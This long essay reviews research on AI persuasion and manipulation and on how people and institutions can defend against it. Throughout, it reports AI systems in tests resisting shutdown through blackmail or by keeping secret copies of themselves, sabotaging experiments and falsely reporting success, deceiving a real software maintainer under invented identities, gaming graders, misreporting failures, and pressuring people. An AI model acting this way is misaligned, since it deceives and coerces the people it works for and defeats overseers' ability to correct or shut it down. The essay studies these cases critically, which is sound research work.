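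The aim could instead be the system's own, acquired as a by-product of training. If developers trained the system on users' ratings, and users rated versions higher when those versions talked them into staying longer, it may have learned to prolong its sessions although nobody wanted that. Or it may have acquired some other goal, such as protecting a piece of research, and inferred that the administrator's consent would help.

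Some cases are mixed. If a user tells the system to finish a proof by Monday, and the system deceives the administrator so that it can finish, the user set the end but the system chose the means. Much of the evidence about what models do comes from mixed cases like this.

### Why almost any goal might do

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a system with almost any goal has reasons to keep running, to keep its goal unchanged and to gather resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) lists convincing others to do what serves the system's goal as a subgoal that would help with many final goals. Persuasion also takes few resources for a system that acts mainly through words.

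In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) puts the argument in mathematical form by imagining an agent with randomly chosen preferences. Suppose, for example, that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent bring about any of nine others. If we know nothing about what it wants, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it would rather stay on is nine in ten.

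The argument works here because staying on clearly gives the agent more to choose from. In many other choices, neither option clearly offers more. For example, a system that could win the trust of either an engineer or a finance director would gain different things from each, and its goals determine which is worth more. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options, so the argument often can't predict what an agent will do. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It also assumes that the agent consistently pursues whatever it values most, which may not be true of a language model.

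### Scruples, muddle and easier methods

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the argument because showing that something would help an agent doesn't show that the agent will do it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. A language model may have learned such scruples too. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

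A model's refusal in a chat is weak evidence of what it will do when it uses tools to carry out tasks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat. This was enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but not for models that used tools. Thorstad's objection also concerns a system that takes power from all of humanity, which is a much bigger step than asking for two more days of running time. To take that power, a system would have to set aside nearly every other value. A system that wanted two more days could ask honestly and give good reasons without going against its values. The objection is therefore stronger against lies and blackmail than against persuasion in general.

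A different objection is that models have no stable goals to pursue. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 3, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, the error is still 9, but all from variance. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias. The researchers found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but often less so on hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

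This is good evidence against a single fixed plan shared by every copy of a model, but weaker evidence against the kind of persuasion Hinton described, because the researchers measured differences between separate runs. A model that blackmails its operator in one run out of ten would look inconsistent, but the operator in that run would still face a coherent threat. Persuading one person may take only one conversation, though a campaign over several months would need more stable aims.

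A system might also have easier methods than persuasion. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project that it thought would harm another AI model. According to the project's records, it had already objected twice, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced some of the data with zeros, so that the experiment would do nothing, and reported success. It did something similar in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test, so its behaviour in a real laboratory could differ.

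### What training on approval teaches

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how training could produce manipulation nobody had asked for. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A model acting as a booking assistant learned to hide failed bookings, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what it had done. Another, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage people's harmful wishes.

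In a further test, only 2 per cent of the therapist's users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one with anyone else. A model that encouraged everyone would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per user, while one that encouraged only susceptible users would average 0.02. Having few susceptible users does not prevent the behaviour if the model can recognise them, and it makes the behaviour harder for a tester to find.

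The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. When they used another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk people out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. When asked to write out its reasoning, the therapist model nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

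All these users were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The descriptions of the susceptible characters also hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without such hints. Williams and colleagues cite a similar finding with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince people of wrong answers in lower-stakes tasks. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which people wanted more time with an AI companion as the weeks passed but enjoyed it less. Training on immediate preferences could favour a companion like that, though those studies didn't show a model pursuing attachment as a goal.

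A model that flatters a certain kind of user may only have picked up a habit. It would be closer to having an end of its own if it worked out what its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training, rewards and changed its behaviour to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run.

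The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task.

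| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify a report. In tests of coding style, as training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users and developers, while their preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

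This is the best evidence that training can create an aim that conflicts with what developers want. However, it comes from a single training run without safety training, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results. The test also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal from further training. Either model would have a reason to persuade people only if people did the grading or could influence it.

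### Blackmail and its aftermath

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models working at a fictional company learned that an employee was having an affair and that the company was about to take them offline. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

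An open threat is coercion, not persuasion, so these tests are poor evidence of the models' skill with words. They matter because the models used a secret about a person to stay in operation, and nobody had told them to. But the scenario was contrived, since a few emails gave the model a strong goal, a threat to that goal and one conspicuous piece of leverage.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training had not rewarded blackmail. They think that safety training left a gap, which Claude filled with what it had learned from text about how AI systems behave, and that it treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story to continue. In a related test about sabotage, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on new stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. If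 this explanation is right, Claude may have learned the motive from fiction as well as the technique. A model playing a scheming computer could send the same blackmail email without any lasting wish to survive.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports. Haiku 4.5's own score is less reassuring because Anthropic had trained it on very similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 the same way, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. When researchers suppressed the internal signals by which Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent, according to Lynch and colleagues. Anthropic did not train later models on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of a real improvement.

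Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation much closer to persuasion. Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate a new model's safety. It complained to management and at first accepted the decision to go ahead. Then a colleague resigned and the evidence vanished from a shared drive. Claude tried to email outside auditors, but the software blocked the message.

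So Claude turned to Jenny, a nervous junior researcher who had been asking it what was going on. It sent her a link to the files, warned that they might soon disappear, and told her that other laboratories were praising the false result. It said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, then promised that if she acted she "wouldn't be alone". Claude helped her word a question, which she eventually posted to outside researchers.

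Nearly everything Claude told Jenny was true within the story. Its goal was apparently honesty about safety rather than survival, and it had been instructed to do the right thing "even when it's hard". Good values may therefore not stop a model from trying to sway people, since here they gave Claude a reason to try to sway Jenny. It turned to her only after its other attempts had failed. Another AI system played all the human characters, and the researchers had been searching for failures, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

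In another of their simulations, Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When the shutdown came, Gemini published its memory files online and asked readers to copy them. When told to take the files down, it removed the public request and kept a secret copy. This comes closer than the other cases to Hinton's scenario, since the model asked people to help it survive. But the simulation was also a story about a rogue agent, and the model may have recognised it as one.

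### Talking to a real maintainer

During AISI's cyber security test of July 2026, an agent pressed a real person who maintained a software project to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. AISI had set the agent a puzzle and given it internet access, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agent researched the project's maintainers and argued for the code under several invented identities. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

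Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI concluded that it did all this to solve the puzzle it had been set, so the end was not its own. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the puzzle seem impossible to solve within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents broke the rules in other runs where they had what they needed. AISI does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

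Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and accounted for nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the rate of about one in five is less alarming than it would otherwise be.

Another agent published an attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib. Lynch and colleagues say that he had rejected the agent's code and that it was trying to coerce him into changing his mind. As in the previous case, a person was preventing the agent from completing its task.

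### Pressure or disposition?

One reading is that these are isolated failures, in which researchers or circumstances put a model under unusual pressure, its training didn't cover the situation, and it did something bad that better training can prevent. The fall in blackmail supports this reading, as does the rarity of some of the worst behaviour. In the sabotage simulation, the only covert interference in 200 runs of ten models came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one run of Kimi K2.6.

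Another reading is that the failures are early signs of a disposition that would reappear in new forms after developers trained away the old ones. The best evidence for this is the growing deference to the grader in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also counted five times as many reported incidents by March 2026 as in the previous October, according to NDTV's *Increasing Number Of AI Chatbots Engaging In Scheming And Deceptive Behaviour*. But reports would also rise if more people used AI agents or looked for misbehaviour.

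Models seem to have learned to finish tasks by any available means, which sometimes include persuading people, and the evidence fits this disposition better than a wish for survival or power. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations. This disposition is worrying enough for a maintainer, but a system like this would have no reason to persuade anyone once it had finished the task.

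Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, explain why anecdotes can't settle the question. In the 1970s, researchers believed they had taught apes sign language, until Herbert Terrace studied videos of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Researchers who revise a scenario until a model misbehaves risk a similar mistake. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to use proper control conditions and to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do without instructions.

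Lynch and colleagues ran one experiment of the kind they want. They asked models to judge whether another AI system had obeyed its operator. The system had plainly refused on moral grounds. When Claude Opus 4.8 read that a verdict of disobedience would help train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong verdict 74 per cent of the time. When it read that a verdict of obedience would be used against such models, it was wrong only 3 per cent of the time. The case was the same, so the difference must come from what the model read about the consequences. This is much better evidence that the model has an end of its own than a dramatic transcript would be, although the researchers chose cases Claude was likely to care about.

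A similar experiment could test persuasion directly. A model would advise real operators on whether to stop a long-running job, which would be its own in half the cases and an identical job belonging to another system in the rest. If operators kept the job running 60 per cent of the time in both cases, the model might favour finishing jobs in general. If they kept the other system's job running 60 per cent of the time but the model's own 75 per cent, the extra 15 points would suggest that the model was arguing in its own interest. Researchers could then tell the model that stopping would serve the user better. If the gap disappeared, commitment to the task would explain it, and if it remained, the model would be pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned.

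## How well can people defend themselves?

When an assistant advises an operator on whether to stop a job, the operator can try to find out who is talking to him and why. He can also argue, check the facts, wait or ask a colleague, but he can't run a controlled experiment on the assistant. The sixth premise is that defences like these, along with those of developers and the law, would fall short. Researchers have tested some of the listener's defences much more thoroughly than others, and the simplest has performed worst.

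### Knowing that it is a machine

In one experiment, labelling messages as AI-written barely changed how persuasive they were, though such labels are meant to make readers more careful. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label. About 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it.

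Earlier results were more mixed. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. The experiment measured those ratings rather than changes of opinion. In another experiment the survey describes, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

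People talking to a chatbot may already know it is an AI without a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and evidence. The chatbot moved views 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98 per cent of the unlabelled group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30 per cent of them remembered seeing a label that wasn't there.

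A capable persuader could therefore mostly ignore a label. Labels might still help against impersonation. For example, if an agent argues under several invented names, labels could show that its apparent supporters are all machines.

### Knowing what it wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. These people moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but were hardly any angrier.

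Even a vague warning can help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48 per cent, but this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people rated their views right after the conversation. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable further protection.

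The largest effect came from warnings during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) adapted the PUPPET experiments on hidden aims. Its 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that was trying to promote a harmful belief. After the third exchange, about half began to see notes on the chatbot's replies that named any manipulative tactic, highlighted the words that used it and explained the hidden incentive behind it. People who saw the notes moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

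The chatbot wrote down its tactic and incentive before each reply, and the software that produced those notes read them from this plan, which no ordinary user could do. When two researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The experiment therefore shows how much people benefit from knowing the chatbot's purpose, but not how they could find it out.

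Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them doesn't always help people resist. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot promoted sponsored products, and about 61 per cent of people chose one. When people saw labels on these products and were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps shoppers already assume that a shop wants to sell them something.

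Warnings also failed in an experiment on flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but left them about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A warning about a political chatbot gives people a reason to resist its arguments, whereas a flattering chatbot tells them what they already want to believe. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels create a false sense of protection.

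Warnings about personal targeting have done no better. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added pop-up warnings to political advertisements matched to the viewer's personality. Across three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive, and the warnings made no meaningful difference. These studies, too, measured only how persuasive people rated the advertisements. Such a warning tells viewers why they are seeing an advertisement but gives them no reason to doubt what it says.

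Disclosing the persuader's purpose also requires someone who knows it and is willing to reveal it. A firm that secretly steers its customers would have to admit doing so. If a system had formed an aim of its own, its developer might not know what to disclose. Orchinik and Rand's general warning avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing the aim. An administrator could post a standing reminder that any AI system might argue for its own continuation, though people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

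### Arguing back

Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own position, which tends to strengthen it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on whether people argue less with a machine. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. They all talked to a language model that argued against their view, but some believed it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and were persuaded more.

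The reason seems to be that they saw no point in arguing. Many said that an AI's position was fixed, or that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion. When Tomaino told participants that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants got a message they couldn't answer. This fits Gallegos and colleagues' result, since their readers couldn't reply either.

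Dolan (2025) reports a conflicting result in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. People may defend a conspiracy theory more vigorously than a preference for morning exercise, whoever is arguing with them.

Smith and colleagues recorded how people responded once the notes had exposed the chatbot's tactics. They sorted 1,927 messages from the group with notes into types, counting a few as more than one type. A positive correlation in the table means that people who sent more of that type of message moved further towards the harmful belief.

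| What the user did | Share of messages | Correlation with movement towards the chatbot's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Went along with it | 40.5% | +0.28 |
| Disputed the advice | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirected it, for instance by asking for other options | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Showed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% | −0.08 |

The most common response was to go along with the chatbot, even though its tactics were labelled on the screen. People disputed its advice about six times as often as they challenged its motives. The correlations between arguing and resisting persuasion are weak, and people who are hard to persuade probably argue more anyway, so the arguing may not have protected them. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, which a determined persuader would not do.

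MIT Sloan describes a study that shows what can happen without such an instruction. When consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's answer to a business problem, it defended the answer harder the more they pressed. Objections also give a persuader information. If the administrator says he wants to shut the system down because of the electricity bill, he reveals which reason it has to overcome. And arguing back strengthens whatever the listener already believes, so it protects mistaken views as well as sound ones.

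### Practising on weak arguments

In 1961 the American psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease through vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that a weakened form of an argument prompts people to work out a defence, which they can then use against the full-strength version. An operator's training might include the claim "Stopping this job now will waste a week of work", followed by an explanation of how to check whether the job can resume from a saved copy.

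In a 2010 analysis, Banas and Rains pooled experiments on this method, called inoculation, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of resistance to about the 66th. They also found that the protection extended to arguments the training had not covered.

Modern versions of inoculation usually teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of preparing them for one argument. In the largest test, researchers placed 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas before YouTube clips, reaching about 5.4 million users. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) reported that viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content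 without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

The protection people get from training fades. Maertens and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people and found that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded faster. Reminders helped the effects last. A company could therefore repeat its operators' training every few weeks, but a persuader that had months could wait until the effects weakened between sessions.

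Most of this research used posts, articles and videos. According to *AI Watchdog*, it is unclear whether the training works in a live conversation that mixes honest help with manipulation. The closest test is Orchinik and Rand's, which used a warning but no practice on weakened arguments. Courses also teach people to notice scapegoating and emotional language, but the most persuasive chatbots in the British opinion experiments relied mainly on presenting many facts. Someone trained to spot manipulative techniques might not find any in those conversations.

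### Telling true from false

In the contests between AI and human experts, listeners showed little ability to notice false claims, which could have helped them resist a flood of facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as closely associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with persuasion.

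This isn't very surprising, because a false figure for hospital waiting times looks much like a true one. Checking each of the AI's 37 or so claims for two minutes would take more than an hour.

But a listener doesn't have to check them all. Suppose 30 per cent of the claims are false, as in the most persuasive conversations of the 2025 experiments, and the listener picks five at random. The chance of finding at least one false claim is:

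1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

One bad statistic doesn't refute the argument, but it is a good reason to trust the other 36 less. People seem to react this way, since Claude's partners in the quiz experiments grew more wary. A capable persuader could pass spot checks by using only true claims and leaving out the inconvenient ones. The listener would then have to work out what was missing, which is much harder than looking up a number.

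### Waiting, leaving or asking someone else

Some evidence supports waiting before deciding, since AI's effect on opinions in the expert contests had mostly faded after five to ten months. But few decisions can wait that long. If about 40 per cent of an effect remains after a month and it fades at a steady rate, about 97 per cent would remain the next morning. The effect may fade faster at first, but waiting overnight probably helps mainly by giving people time to check the claims. A persuader can try to prevent this by inventing a deadline.

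Researchers have hardly tested whether people can protect themselves by leaving the conversation. Smith and colleagues required at least seven messages from each person, so they couldn't observe who would have left earlier, and they suggest that future studies do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr let people leave after two exchanges, and those who knew the chatbot's purpose stayed slightly longer than those who didn't. The warning might still have kept people from starting the conversation if they hadn't been paid to take part. Leaving early may not help much, because in the 2025 experiments a single 200-word message from GPT-4.5 had about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation.

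Asking someone else is probably the most sensible defence, but there is little evidence for it. MIT Sloan advises organisations to have staff check a model's answers outside the chat. This is good advice, particularly if the model defends its answers when challenged, but it is not an experimental result. People in the persuasion experiments were alone with the chatbot, so the results can't show how much a colleague's opinion would have helped. A colleague who hadn't been part of the conversation would at least not have heard 37 claims in favour of one side. This advantage disappears if the colleague hears only the operator's summary or uses the same assistant.

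### Are people hard to fool?

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until they no longer benefited from listening. People therefore evolved what he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already know, consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart, and accept good arguments even for conclusions they dislike. He points out that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail to change minds. He thinks people reject true information more often than they accept false information.

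Much of the experimental evidence fits this account. Facts changed more minds than stories did, lists of manipulative tactics added little, and covert remarks over eight weeks barely changed anyone's views. Listeners who learned what a political chatbot was trying to do resisted it more. Stafford makes a similar point about microtargeting in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. Some advertisements persuade better than others, but this doesn't make people less reasonable, because persuasion isn't mind control. A listener who changes her mind about a railway after hearing accurate passenger forecasts, for example, has not been fooled.

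The false claims are harder to reconcile with Mercier's view. Listeners can't have weighed the evidence very well if false evidence persuaded them about as well as true evidence. Mercier could reply that a mistaken opinion about railways did them no harm, so they had little reason to be careful. That reply is weaker for the people who invested part of a real bonus after talking to Gemini, although the amounts were small.

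Enjoying thinking may not protect people from persuasion. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people held on to their first opinions to some extent even after repeated AI arguments. Those who were more susceptible trusted language models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, and had a greater need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed thinking more. People who enjoy thinking may pay more attention to arguments, which helps them only if the arguments are good.

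The experiments therefore don't refute Mercier's claim that people are vigilant, but they do suggest that vigilance depends on the evidence people have about a speaker. Listeners judge a speaker partly by competence, motives and past record. An assistant that has given an operator correct answers for months looks competent, seems to have no selfish motives and has an excellent record. If it then started to pursue an aim of its own, an operator using ordinary vigilance would go on trusting it.

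### The cost of distrust

If the operator distrusted everything the assistant told him, he would reject its good advice too. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are sound and 5 serve a hidden aim, and he normally follows 80 per cent of each kind. If a warning halved both rates to 40 per cent, he would follow 2 fewer bad recommendations but also 38 fewer good ones. The warning would help him overall only if following a bad recommendation did more than 19 times as much harm as following a good one did good.

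The successful warnings may have some of this drawback too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued with facts and evidence, so their disclosure may have kept some people from reasonably changing their minds in response to good information. They acknowledge this trade-off for governments and others who want to inform people with chatbots. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, but they did not test whether people who had read the warning could still tell good arguments from bad. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, trust in AI assistants fell once people learned that the chatbot had been manipulating them, with or without the notes.

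A warning that applied only to certain requests would do much less harm. The administrator could take the assistant's advice about spreadsheets as he always has, and insist on outside evidence when it asks to keep running, get more access or hide something from his colleagues. Such requests are rare, and a wrong decision about one could easily do more than 19 times as much harm as a bad spreadsheet formula. But a patient persuader could split a large request into several small ones that didn't look like the kind he had learned to check.

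## What can developers, institutions and law do?

People other than the operator can make a manipulative request less dangerous before it reaches the operator. A developer can train the model not to mislead, an employer can require a second signature, and a legislature can fine firms whose systems manipulate people. How well each defence works depends on whether the adversary is a hostile deployer (the firm or person who puts the model to use), somebody who has downloaded and retrained a model, or the model itself.

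### Telling a model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a safeguard inside the model. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed either to promote or to rebut it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, and what share of the model's claims the software rated clearly false when the model was promoting a theory.

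| Model | False claims when promoting | Effect of promoting (points) | Effect of rebutting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, these models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they rebutted them. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference. The ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as did the version without safeguards. After talking to GPT-4o, one participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. In the first experiment, though, rebuttal moved 16 per cent of people by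 at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for promotion.

These figures compare each person's belief before and after the conversation, because the study had no control group that talked about something else. Earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in such groups, so the omission probably matters little. The participants had chosen theories they were undecided about, and firm believers or sceptics might have changed their beliefs less.

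Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left rebuttal almost as effective as before. In about 15 per cent of the promoting conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the others, promotion raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64 per cent of the standard model's 11.9. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model's changing sides, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments contributed more, since the fall from 11.9 to 7.6 accounts for 4.3 of the 7.3 points lost. That split is rough, because the model probably changed sides on the theories hardest to defend with facts.

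The fourth experiment gave newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Three of them promoted the theories readily, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 per cent of conversations. The paper's abstract describes it as almost entirely refusing, but it refused outright in only about 16 per cent. In 62.5 per cent of conversations it argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points on average. OpenAI's training had apparently given GPT-5.2 a truth rule that this prompt couldn't override. The result was good for the participants, but the model was persuading people of something its deployer had not asked for. A deployer with honest aims might want to know when a model is doing that.

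Corrections also worked. After the conversations in which the model promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant with the theory about aircraft ended at 10 per cent. But the correction came immediately, from people who knew exactly what the first model had claimed. Somebody misled by a stranger's chatbot is unlikely to get a correction that is as quick or as well informed.

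### Accurate arguments that mislead

Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o moved people towards theories that were mostly false. Lies were not essential in the other experiments either. Among conversations that promoted a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Costello and colleagues call this method paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

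A rule against false statements can't stop a system from misleading people by leaving facts out, because the rule tests statements one at a time. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on whether an administrator should leave a job running over the weekend, four in favour and six against. Together they give him a slight reason to stop the job. A system that mentions only the four in favour gives him a strong reason to continue, though each statement would pass a fact-check. To notice the problem, a checker would have to know the other six facts and judge that they mattered.

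Developers could require models to present both sides. Somebody would have to decide which omissions are serious, and the rule would get in the way of legitimate work, such as drafting a closing speech for a defence lawyer. It would also be hard to apply to disputes about values. People can agree on every fact about basic income and still disagree about whether a government should pay it.

Conspiracy theories are also a favourable test for a truth rule, because there are usually fewer accurate facts to support a false theory. A system arguing that it should stay switched on might have many accurate facts to use. The rule would still bar it from inventing deadlines and approvals, which a busy operator may find hardest to check.

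### What the developers have promised

Large developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name the capabilities that would worry them most and describe what they would do if a model acquired them. Three leading developers treat persuasion differently.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. Such a model would normally need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before its public release. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society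 can develop defences. It calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially", so nobody outside the company can tell which experimental result would cross it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

The manipulation threshold covers only misuse by people. A model that persuaded its operator to leave it running so that it could pursue its own ends would fall under another part of the framework, which covers models that might escape human control. That part tracks whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. Its definition doesn't mention persuading the overseers, though that would be one way to get around oversight.

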